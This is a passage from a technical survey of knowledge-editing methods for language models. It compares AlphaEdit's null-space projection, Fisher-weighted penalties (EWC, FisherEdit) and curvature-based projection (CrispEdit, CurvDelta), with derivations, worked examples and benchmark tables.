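The average moves by 1.56 points on Qwen, more than the maximum of 0.81 that Yang and colleagues report, which does hold for Llama and Olmo. Most of the drop on Qwen at λ = 0.001 comes from specificity, which falls by almost 4 points.

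The projector does have some effect. Yang and colleagues edited Llama with a plain size penalty of λ = 0.001 and no projector, as a baseline for their own editor. Specificity was 72.2, compared with 75.0 for AlphaEdit at the same λ, while efficacy was equal and generalization differed by 0.3. When they reshuffled the edits three times, AlphaEdit's specificity had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the gap is probably real. A few dozen directions can have a disproportionate effect because the reference keys are largest along them.

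Yang and colleagues tested a stricter threshold by lowering τ so that P removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. They explain that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs.

In the formula for a single edit, removing directions shortens P k*, so the size penalty suppresses more of the change. With λ = 1, the edit makes 91% of the requested change if ‖P k*‖² is 10, 50% if it is 1, and 9% if it is 0.1. Some of the gain in specificity may therefore come from edits that barely took effect. Sugawara and Okada warn about this in their own scores, since an unedited model would have perfect specificity by their definition.

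### Too restrictive or too permissive

Yang and colleagues' result seems to contradict the common complaint that null-space editing leaves too little room for the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* argues that projection reduces the change at the edited key, especially when much of that key lies along directions prominent in the reference keys. CrispEdit's case for a curvature rule also includes a proof that the rule permits more directions than null-space projection. The complaint is correct for an exact null space, which permits no directions in a typical model, and it becomes more accurate as the threshold gets stricter, but at the default threshold nearly every direction is available.

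How much of the intended change an edit delivers also depends on when the projection happens. AlphaEdit solves for the update within the permitted directions, although the cross-lingual paper describes it as projecting MEMIT's finished update. Suppose half of the edited key's squared length lies along forbidden directions. Projecting a finished isotropic update then halves the delivered change. Solving within the permitted directions can still deliver all of it if λ is small, but the update's squared length is twice that of the isotropic update before projection.

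Sugawara and Okada test both versions on GPT-2 XL. They compare ordinary edits with merged edits, in which groups edit the same model separately and then merge their updates. Each row below covers the same 5,000 facts. The second column gives the length of the update's component along forbidden directions, as a share of the whole update's length.

| Update | Share along forbidden directions | Efficacy | Neighboring answers kept |
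|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 97.1 | 64.4 |
| MEMIT | 26.6% | 90.8 | 64.4 |
| MEMIT from ten groups, merged and then projected | 0% | 82.5 | 71.9 |
| AlphaEdit from ten groups, simply added up | 0% | 51.2 | 51.1 |

Merging MEMIT's updates without the projection gave almost the same scores as ordinary MEMIT, so projecting the finished update lowered efficacy by about 8 points. AlphaEdit avoided that loss, but it preserved no more neighboring answers than MEMIT, even though part of MEMIT's update lay in forbidden directions. The update in the last row lies entirely within the permitted directions, yet it changed almost half of the neighboring answers, presumably because ten separately computed updates add up to far too large a change.

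### The metric that governs the edit

AlphaEdit's stated metric gives forbidden directions an infinite cost and charges only for size in the others. When P is close to the identity, the cost of an update is approximately

λ ‖ΔW‖² + ‖ΔW K_p‖²

AlphaEdit uses identity weighting with protection for earlier edits. The Wikipedia data still determines which few dozen directions the editor excludes, but doesn't affect how the editor weighs the thousands that remain. So although AlphaEdit is designed around a covariance matrix, it behaves mostly as if it only limited the size of the weight change.

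The description of an editing method can't rule this out, but two checks that take little compute can help. The first is to compute ‖P k‖²/‖k‖² for the edited keys and for keys from text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. If the ratio is close to one for both, the projection hardly distinguishes between them. The second is to repeat the edits with P replaced by the identity and λ unchanged, and to compare the results on neighboring facts and on text that the reference sample doesn't cover.

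## Weighting by Fisher information: elastic weight consolidation and FisherEdit

After finding that AlphaEdit's projector had little effect, Yang and colleagues kept the size penalty but weighted it by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. The penalty is therefore larger for changes to weights that affect the output more. This weighting relates the penalty to the KL divergence between old and new predictions, which De Cao and colleagues had wanted to limit directly.

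### From KL divergence to Fisher information

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives to answer y on input x, and let s be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights that the edit may change. The Fisher information matrix is the average

F = E[s sᵀ]

over the reference inputs and, for each input, over answers drawn with the model's own probabilities. A diagonal entry of F is large when a small change to that one weight moves the log-probabilities a lot.

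Now write the update as one long vector u and expand the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions in powers of u. Yang and colleagues go through the steps for an edited layer:

- The constant term is zero, because a distribution has no divergence from itself.
- The linear term contains the sum of p ∇log p over all answers. This equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1, so the term is zero as well.
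- The quadratic term is ½ uᵀHu, where H is minus the average of ∇² log p. Since ∇² log p = ∇²p / p − s sᵀ, and the ∇²p parts sum to zero for the same reason as before, H equals F.

For a small update, therefore,

KL ≈ ½ uᵀ F u

If a single weight sets the log-odds between the two cities in the model that puts 0.9 on "Seattle" and 0.1 on one other city, that weight's Fisher information is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If an update lowers the log-odds by 0.1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.00045, and the exact value is 0.00046.

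The Fisher-weighted length of an update also doesn't depend on how one parameterizes the model. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) relies on this property. In a network with simple ReLU units, one can multiply all the weights into a unit by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10 without changing what the network computes. An isotropic penalty on the outgoing weights would then be a hundredth as large for the same change in behavior, while the Fisher-weighted penalty would stay the same.

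For a prediction that depends on the edited layer at one token, the gradient with respect to W is g kᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The diagonal Fisher entry for the weight in row i and column j is the average of g_i² k_j². Unlike key covariance, Fisher information includes g, so it gives less weight to output changes that have little effect on the prediction.

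### Model Fisher, empirical Fisher and the diagonal

One edited matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. Most methods keep only the diagonal, so the penalty becomes a weighted sum of squares, ½ Σ F_ij ΔW_ij².

Many programs take a second shortcut and use the answer recorded in the dataset, where the definition uses answers drawn from the model. The shortcut gives the empirical Fisher, and the version in the definition is often called the model Fisher. In the Seattle example, the squared gradient is 0.01 for the answer "Seattle" and 0.81 for the other city. Averaging these with the model's probabilities gives a model Fisher of 0.09, but if the dataset lists Seattle as the answer, the empirical Fisher is 0.01.

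*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of the model Fisher. The two agree only if the model's probabilities match those in the data and there is enough data. In least-squares regression, the empirical Fisher shrinks to zero as the model fits its training data, while the model Fisher approaches the true curvature of the loss. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also calls the empirical Fisher considerably less useful than the model Fisher as a curvature matrix.

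Saving computation is a poor reason to prefer the empirical Fisher. Drawing one answer from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the model Fisher, and Kunstner and colleagues note that this takes no more computation than using the recorded answer. Averaging over every possible answer would take much more for a language model, since each token in the vocabulary needs its own gradient.

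### Elastic weight consolidation

The Fisher penalty comes from continual learning, where a network has to learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A has produced the weights θ*, the network trains on task B with the loss

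L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to task A. It can also be derived in Bayesian terms by using the posterior over the weights after task A as the prior for task B. EWC approximates this posterior by a Gaussian centered on θ*, with variances proportional to 1/F_i.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. A uniform penalty on weight changes protected the first task but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. On sequences of ten Atari games, an agent with ordinary training never kept more than one game's worth of skill. An agent with EWC learned several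 games, though it performed worse than ten separately trained networks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether the Fisher matrix correctly identifies harmless changes by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned the game Breakout. As expected, noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less harm than uniform noise of the same size. But noise restricted to the null space of the Fisher matrix did as much harm as the low-Fisher noise, when it should have done none. They concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

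The original paper didn't specify how to compute F, and implementations differ. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions on a small image dataset split into five tasks. Accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 84.9% with the exact diagonal, 83.8% with labels sampled from the model and 83.3% with the dataset's own labels. Computing the exact diagonal on only 500 examples gave 84.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points or more, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. The choice of version had a much clearer effect on the best λ, which differed by orders of magnitude on an easier set of tasks. An editor who takes λ from another paper may therefore get a far weaker or stronger penalty than intended.

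### Confident answers get almost no weight

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the empirical Fisher without any appeal to curvature, by asking what it preserves. Suppose we want each old example's loss to stay where it was. If g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, a small update u changes the loss by about gᵀu. Averaging the square of this change over the old examples gives

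uᵀ M u, where M is the average of g gᵀ

For the usual log-probability loss, M is exactly the empirical Fisher.

This explains which examples it protects. By the chain rule, g = Jᵀr, where J describes how the model's output scores change with its weights, and r is the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores. If the model uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the recorded answer and 0 elsewhere. When the model gives the recorded answer probability p = 1 − ε, r's entry for that answer is −ε and its other entries add up to ε. The squared length of r is then between ε² and 2ε², so as ε shrinks, the example's weight in M falls as ε².

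With two possible answers, the weights work out as follows. The model Fisher, for comparison, falls only in proportion to ε.

| Probability of the recorded answer | Weight in the empirical Fisher | Weight in the model Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

One example with an uncertain prediction thus counts as much as 2,500 examples that the model gets right with 99% confidence, if their scores are equally sensitive to the weights. This fits the goal of preserving the loss, since a small update hardly changes the loss on a confidently predicted example. But a long series of updates can still make the model forget that example, and the penalty does little to prevent this.

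Examples with wrong labels have the opposite effect, because the model gives the recorded answer a low probability. When Wiest trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the trace of the empirical Fisher.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, had already described the vanishing weight of confident examples in image classifiers. Their remedy is to reverse the sign of all the output scores while computing the Fisher matrix. The model then appears to be confidently wrong about the examples it knows best, which gives them large gradients. Wiest's remedy also applies to other kinds of loss. It divides each example's contribution by the squared length of r:

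M = average of g gᵀ / (‖r‖² + τ)

Without the small number τ, this penalizes how far an output moves from its surface of constant loss, rather than how much the loss changes. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had derived the same normalization to speed up training. In the flipped-label experiment, the normalization reduced the wrong labels' share from 78% to 5%, which matches their share of the data.

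τ avoids division by zero, but it brings back some of the old problem. Wiest sets τ to 1% of the median of ‖r‖². An example whose ε is a tenth of the median example's then keeps about half its weight, and one whose ε is a hundredth keeps about 1%.

In the main test, an image classifier learned 200 classes from ImageNet-R in ten groups of 20. Normalization raised the final accuracy from 64.2% to 66.2%, a gain of 2.00 points with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 3.07. EWC with answers drawn from the model reached 64.8%. Both EWC and the normalized version did best at the largest λ Wiest tried, so a wider search might change the gap between them.

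Normalization did not improve results on TRACE, a set of language tasks, where the difference was −0.11 points with an interval of −1.48 to 1.27. Ordinary EWC scored 57.0% there, the same as training without a penalty. The result is therefore little evidence about whether normalization would help a language model when a Fisher penalty does make a difference.

### How FisherEdit computes an update

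Yang and colleagues brought the EWC penalty into closed-form editing. With the keys K₁ of the new facts, the requested changes R and the keys K_p of earlier edits, FisherEdit minimizes

‖ΔW K₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔW K_p‖² + λ Σ F_ij ΔW_ij²

The first two terms are the same as in other sequential editors. The third replaces both the projector and the isotropic penalty of AlphaEdit.

Every weight now has its own penalty, but the rows of the update don't interact, so FisherEdit can solve for each row separately. Let D_i be the diagonal matrix of the Fisher values in row i, and r_i the corresponding row of R. Setting the derivative to zero gives

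ΔW_i = r_i K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λ D_i)⁻¹

FisherEdit can therefore give each row its own input weights, which a single matrix A can't do. Suppose the Fisher values are (100, 1) for the first output and (1, 100) for the second, and the edit should change both outputs by 1 at the key (1, 1). With a very small λ, the rows of the update are about (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01), so each row changes the sensitive weight very little. With a larger λ, rows with high Fisher values get less of their requested change, so the new value can point in a different direction from the one that the gradient search found. This can happen with any soft penalty that weights outputs differently.

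Inverting a matrix with 14,336 rows and columns for every row of the update would take too long. An algebraic identity reduces each inversion to solving a system with one equation per edited key, including the keys of earlier edits. FisherEdit took 213 seconds per 100 edits, compared with 196 for AlphaEdit, but its preparation took 18 minutes instead of almost 11 hours. The systems grow with every edit, and Yang and colleagues say longer runs remain an unsolved problem.

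### What the calibration set contributes

FisherEdit estimates F once, from 1,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU. The KL argument justifies the model Fisher, but FisherEdit uses the empirical Fisher, computed with the recorded answers, so it has the weighting that Wiest describes. A question on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 10% counts at least 4,000 times as much as one at 99%, other things being equal. Llama-3-8B gets about a third of MMLU wrong, so those questions probably account for most of the penalty. Drawing the answers from the model or normalizing the gradients would add little computation to the preparation.

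The choice of MMLU comes from *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025), which used EWC while training a small language model on Lithuanian text. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English tests. These included MMLU itself but also grade-school mathematics problems, so the benefit extended beyond the calibration questions. Šliogeris et al. acknowledge that the use of MMLU still "asks for a theoretical justification".

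When Yang and colleagues used 50 questions instead of 1,000, specificity on Llama fell from 75.1 to 74.2, and the average of the three editing scores fell from 88.7 to 87.9. Fifty questions can't cover all 57 of MMLU's subjects, so the small drop suggests that the diagonal mostly identifies weights that matter for almost any text and holds little information about particular areas of knowledge.

The estimate of F also changes slowly as edits accumulate. When Yang and colleagues recomputed it after 1,000 edits, 72% to 75% of the weights originally in the top tenth were still in it. Updating F after every batch, using the facts just edited, slightly lowered all the scores.

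### FisherEdit against AlphaEdit

The table shows the results of 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with AlphaEdit at its default λ of 1.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FisherEdit | 99.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
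| Olmo-3-7B | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | FisherEdit | 99.4 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

Part of FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit comes from AlphaEdit's default λ. With the best λ for AlphaEdit on each model, FisherEdit's lead in average score shrinks from 1.1 to 0.3 points on Llama, from 2.4 to 1.9 on Qwen and from 1.4 to 1.0 on Olmo.

The gain in specificity on Llama also depends on the order of the edits. When Yang and colleagues reshuffled them three times, average specificity was 73.9 for FisherEdit and 73.8 for AlphaEdit, while generalization was 92.7 for FisherEdit and 90.2 for AlphaEdit. On this benchmark, a penalty designed to preserve behavior mainly helped the new facts generalize to paraphrases, which does not follow from the KL argument.

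The benefit for preservation was clearer on RippleEdits, which tests other facts about the edited subject. Specificity rose from 33.4 to 42.3 on Olmo and from 45.7 to 51.1 on Mistral-7B, although both scores are still low.

Yang and colleagues' baseline, a plain size penalty, is FisherEdit with all the Fisher values set to one, and its specificity on Llama was 72.2. Since λ stayed the same, setting the values to one may also have changed the overall strength of the penalty. In a narrower test, replacing only the largest 1% of the values with the median lowered specificity to 74.0. These were single runs in the original order, where FisherEdit scored almost 2 points higher than after reshuffling, so they are only moderate evidence that the pattern of the values helps.

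Yang and colleagues tested FisherEdit's effect on ability with HumanEval, IFEval, WinoGrande (which asks what a pronoun refers to), two sets of ARC science questions and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They did not test on MMLU, so none of the scores simply measures performance on the calibration set. But ARC and GPQA are multiple-choice tests that overlap with MMLU in subject matter, so good scores on them are weaker evidence that FisherEdit preserves abilities broadly than good scores on HumanEval, which tests programming.

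FisherEdit kept Llama's scores stable on all six benchmarks, while AlphaEdit lowered its scores on HumanEval and GPQA. The HumanEval result is more informative because writing Python functions has little in common with choosing among four answers. FisherEdit also did better at predicting Wikipedia text, even though AlphaEdit's reference keys come from Wikipedia. This fits the earlier finding that AlphaEdit makes little use of those keys.

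### What a diagonal Fisher misses

A diagonal penalty adds up the costs of changing each weight alone, so it can't tell whether two changes reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose a layer has one output, every reference input has the key (1, 1), and the model is equally sensitive to the output on all of them. The full Fisher matrix is then proportional to

[[1, 1], [1, 1]]

and its diagonal gives both weights the same cost. Now request a change of 1 at the key (1, 0). The full matrix favors the update (1, −1), which leaves the reference output unchanged because the two changes cancel. The diagonal favors (1, 0), which changes the reference output by as much as the edited one. Key covariance would find the first update, so switching to a diagonal Fisher gains information about outputs but loses information about how key entries vary together. Kronecker-factored curvature keeps some of both.

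The quadratic formula is also inaccurate for large changes, especially where the model is most confident. If an edit lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.99 to 0.5 when there is only one alternative, the exact KL divergence is 0.64. The formula gives 0.10 with the model Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher.

Small sequential edits can add up to a large change. EWC penalizes the distance from the original weights, but FisherEdit penalizes each batch's update separately. If ten batches each move a weight by one unit in the same direction, FisherEdit's total penalty is ten times the penalty for a single one-unit move, while a quadratic penalty on the full ten-unit move would be a hundred times that of a one-unit move.

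Finally, like any metric estimated from examples, the penalty can't protect behavior that is absent from the calibration set. It may also fail to protect behavior that the set includes, because a single averaged matrix can hide sensitivity that appears on only a few inputs, as Wiest points out. If some weights matter mainly when the model writes Lithuanian, their Fisher values will be low when estimated from English multiple-choice questions, and the penalty will do little to stop edits from changing them. Yang and colleagues' ability tests are almost entirely in English or Python, so they would probably not detect the damage.

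## Keeping to directions of low loss curvature: CrispEdit and CurvDelta

CrispEdit forbids some directions outright, as AlphaEdit does, but chooses them by their effect on the model's predictions, as FisherEdit does. It also takes into account how weights act together, which a diagonal Fisher matrix can't. Ikram and colleagues start from the constrained problem

minimize L_edit(θ) subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε

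Here L_edit is the loss on the new facts, and L_cap, the capability loss, is the average loss on a reference dataset. The function d measures how far L_cap has moved from its value at the original weights θ₀, and ε is a small tolerance.

Ikram and colleagues replace the constraint with a curvature matrix that they compute once and reuse for later edits. Adding the capability loss to the edit loss and training on both would require a lot of computation at every step, because the reference dataset is usually far larger than the set of edits.

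### From a constraint to a curvature matrix

Write the update as one long vector u. To second order, the capability loss changes by

gᵀu + ½ uᵀHu

where g is its gradient and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Zhu and colleagues dropped the first term by assuming that the model sits at a minimum of the loss. But developers usually stop training a language model before it gets there, and the reference data only stand in for the training data. In practice g is not zero, and H can have negative eigenvalues.

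To get around this, Ikram and colleagues measure change with a Bregman divergence. Let z be the edited model's output scores for some input and z₀ the original scores. The divergence is

D(z, z₀) = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀)

This is the gap between the loss ℓ and its tangent at z₀. Both the gap and its slope are zero at z₀, so the linear term disappears no matter where training stopped.

For a language model, this divergence is KL(P‖Q) between the original and edited predictions. The usual loss for a recorded token y is log Σ exp(z_c) − z_y. Subtracting the tangent cancels the term −z_y, because it is linear, so the divergence doesn't depend on the recorded answer. For example, suppose the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and one other city 0.1 before an edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The loss rises by 0.41 if the dataset lists Seattle as the answer and falls by 1.39 if it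 lists the other city, but the divergence is 0.23 in both cases. The constraint therefore also limits changes that improve the reference loss.

Now let J hold the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and H_z the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Differentiating D twice gives JᵀH_zJ plus terms that each contain a slope of D. Those slopes are zero at the original weights, which leaves

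D ≈ ½ uᵀFu, where F is the average of JᵀH_zJ over the reference data

F is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues because the loss is convex in the scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that F also equals the Fisher information with this loss. CrispEdit and FisherEdit therefore start from the same matrix but differ in how they approximate and use it.

### K-FAC and the projection

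Since F is too large to store, CrispEdit approximates it with K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which makes two simplifications.

The full matrix has a block for every pair of layers. K-FAC keeps only the blocks that pair a layer with itself, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains, so it ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is again g kᵀ, with g now taken at the layer's output. The block is then the average of (k kᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ), and K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

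F ≈ C ⊗ G

C is the key covariance and G is the average of g gᵀ.

If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ, and w is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the update w vᵀ has curvature λμ. It moves the layer's output along w whenever a key has a component along v. CrispEdit ranks all such pairs and forbids the steepest until they account for a share γ of the total curvature, such as 0.9. At each training step, it projects the gradient Q of the edit loss:

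Q′ = U_G ((U_Gᵀ Q U_C) ⊙ M) U_Cᵀ

The columns of U_G and U_C are the eigenvectors, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and M has a 1 for each permitted pair and a 0 for each forbidden one. CrispEdit rewrites the gradient in eigenvector coordinates, sets the forbidden entries to zero and converts the result back.

If the toy layer with C = diag(100, 1) has two outputs and G = diag(1, 0.001), the second output hardly affects the predictions. Setting γ = 0.9 then prevents edits to one of the four weights, while a projection based on C alone, with the same threshold, prevents edits to two.

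| Weight | Curvature | Projection based on C | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output, first key entry | 100 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| First output, second key entry | 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Second output, first key entry | 0.1 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Second output, second key entry | 0.001 | Permitted | Permitted |

The projection doesn't enforce the tolerance ε. At γ = 0.9 the permitted directions can still hold up to a tenth of the total curvature, so a large enough update can exceed any tolerance.

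### More freedom than a null space

Ikram and colleagues prove that every null-space update is also a zero-curvature update. A null-space update leaves the scores on the reference data unchanged, so uᵀFu is zero. The converse is false, because an update can change the layer's output in a way that has no effect on the output of the later layers.

The extra directions therefore let the edit change the model's internal representations of the reference text, as long as its predictions stay the same to second order. This gives the edit more freedom but weakens the protection, because a change that doesn't affect predictions on Wikipedia may affect them on other text. The protection also depends on the later layers staying fixed, but CrispEdit edits five layers at once.

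The proof covers exact null spaces, but AlphaEdit and CrispEdit both use thresholds. AlphaEdit's default threshold excludes so few directions that CrispEdit may well be stricter in practice. Ikram and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's weaker results partly to its having too few directions for edits, but the proof can't establish that. They also argue that AlphaEdit needs such a loose threshold that its null space is a poor approximation, which fits the evidence better.

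### Five metrics on a small network

To compare metrics directly, Ikram and colleagues used a network small enough for the exact Hessian. They trained LeNet-5, an image classifier, to 99% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing. During the second stage they removed the forbidden directions from each gradient, using five different matrices to define them:

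- the exact Hessian of the MNIST loss
- the Gauss-Newton matrix
- K-FAC
- EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one
- the key covariance, as in an older method called Adam-NSCL

For each matrix, varying γ from about 0.2 to 0.9999999 gave a curve of accuracy on digits against accuracy on clothing. The Hessian gave the best trade-off. The Gauss-Newton matrix was close behind, K-FAC and EK-FAC were reasonably close, and key covariance did worse.

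This is good evidence for taking output sensitivity into account, because the training procedure was the same throughout. But the network had to learn a whole new task instead of a few facts. Ikram and colleagues also recomputed the forbidden directions whenever the weights had moved by more than 25%, whereas for language models they measure the reference curvature only once, before editing.

K-FAC may also be less accurate in a large model. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) attributes 41% to 60% of K-FAC's error, depending on the length of training, to the difference between K-FAC and EK-FAC. The two methods share eigenvectors, so this part of the error is in the estimated curvatures, which CrispEdit uses to decide which directions to forbid. Ignoring interactions between layers contributed less to the error, but its share grew with depth.

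### 3,000 edits on Llama

Ikram and colleagues then tested 3,000 edits from each of three datasets on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CrispEdit trained one matrix in each of five layers, using curvature computed from 10,000 Wikipedia samples. GPT-4o mini graded the edited models' free-form answers. The table shows the CounterFact results. "Instructed" prompts began by asking the model to answer the question, and "bare" prompts contained only the question.

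Several baselines are new here. LocBF-FT trains one carefully chosen layer, UltraEdit computes its updates using running statistics, and LoRA trains a low-rank update.

| Method | Efficacy, instructed | Efficacy, bare | Paraphrases, instructed | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
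| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 68.6 | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| LocBF-FT | 61.1 | 10.9 | 41.6 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| UltraEdit | 18.1 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 67.4 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 19.1 | 1.3 | 10.6 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 13.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| LoRA, sequential | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
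| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 66.5 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 73.0 |

Each ability test used only 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3 points. CrispEdit's GSM8K score of 76.5 therefore doesn't show that editing improved the model's arithmetic. The drops to 37.5 for AlphaEdit and 0 for MEMIT are far too large to be due to chance.

AlphaEdit did better on bare questions, by 12 points here and by 45 on the WikiBigEdit dataset (73.9 against 28.4). AlphaEdit edits sequentially, so it is fairer to compare it with the sequential version of CrispEdit, which averages the curvature from each batch of edits into C and G. That version scored lower than AlphaEdit on the new CounterFact facts but kept the model's abilities almost intact. It used only 30 reference samples for CounterFact.

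Adam-NSCL also removes forbidden directions from the gradients, but its scores are close to those of plain fine-tuning. This agrees with the LeNet result, although each baseline ran with its own published settings, and Adam-NSCL's threshold may have removed too little. For CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues chose γ separately for each dataset. The choice matters a lot on CounterFact, where γ = 0.5 gave an efficacy of 45.5 and a GSM8K score of 43.5, while γ = 0.99 gave 51.6 and 76.5. They describe CrispEdit as reasonably robust down to γ = 0.5, but this is true only on the other two datasets.

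The ability tests also don't detect CrispEdit's main weakness, which is damage to facts about neighboring subjects. Its specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.4 to 55.2, compared with 69.1 for AlphaEdit, in a test that compares the probabilities of given answers instead of having the model generate text. CrispEdit did preserve grade-school mathematics much better than AlphaEdit.

CrispEdit's results were also weaker on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where 3,000 zsRE edits lowered the IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8 and the MMLU score by 4 points. On Llama, by contrast, CrispEdit still had an efficacy of 77.4 and a GSM8K score of 71.0 after 10,000 zsRE edits, while AlphaEdit had fallen to almost zero on both.

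### How many reference samples it takes

Ikram and colleagues also varied the number of Wikipedia samples behind the curvature estimate, keeping γ at 0.9 for 3,000 zsRE edits.

| Reference samples | Efficacy, instructed | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no projection) | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
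| 500 | 78.4 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Fifty Wikipedia passages were enough to restore the GSM8K score. They can't contain much arithmetic, so the projection probably protects directions that the model uses for almost any text, as the small calibration set did for FisherEdit. As a result, the method needs little reference data, but good scores on broad tests are weak evidence that the data cover any particular behavior.

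Adding samples beyond 500 lowered efficacy. A larger sample spreads the estimated curvature over more directions, so CrispEdit may have to forbid more of them to cover 90% of the curvature. MMLU scores hardly changed even without the projection, so testing only on MMLU would have made plain fine-tuning look harmless.

### CurvDelta: projecting the update itself

CrispEdit projects the gradients and then passes them to Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang et al., 2026) points out that this last step can move the update outside the permitted space. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which changes the direction of the update because the divisor differs between weights.

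Suppose the only reference key is (1, 2), so an update must be a multiple of (2, −1) to leave the output unchanged. A projected gradient of (0.2, −0.1) is such a multiple, so ordinary gradient descent would not change the output. But Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the step is (−0.01, 0.01), which changes the reference output by 0.01.

CurvDelta avoids this by training an unrestricted matrix δ and applying only its projection to the model:

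ΔW = P_out δ P_in

P_in removes the leading eigenvectors of C, up to a share γ of C's total, and P_out does the same for G. The update ΔW therefore stays in the permitted space however Adam changes δ. A low-rank version, CurvLoRA, writes δ as the product of two thin matrices.

Treating the two sides separately saves memory and time but forbids many more changes than CrispEdit does. In the two-output example, CurvDelta permits changes only to the weight from the second key entry to the second output. In general, the permitted directions hold at most (1 − γ)² of the total curvature, or 1% at γ = 0.9, compared with up to 10% for CrispEdit. CurvDelta also rules out some null-space updates, because it forbids any change along a sensitive output direction, including changes that would not alter the output for any reference key. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes such mixed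 directions, but argue that enough flat ones remain.

In return they get a simple bound on the KL divergence over the preservation set:

KL ≤ ½ Σ κ ‖ΔW‖²

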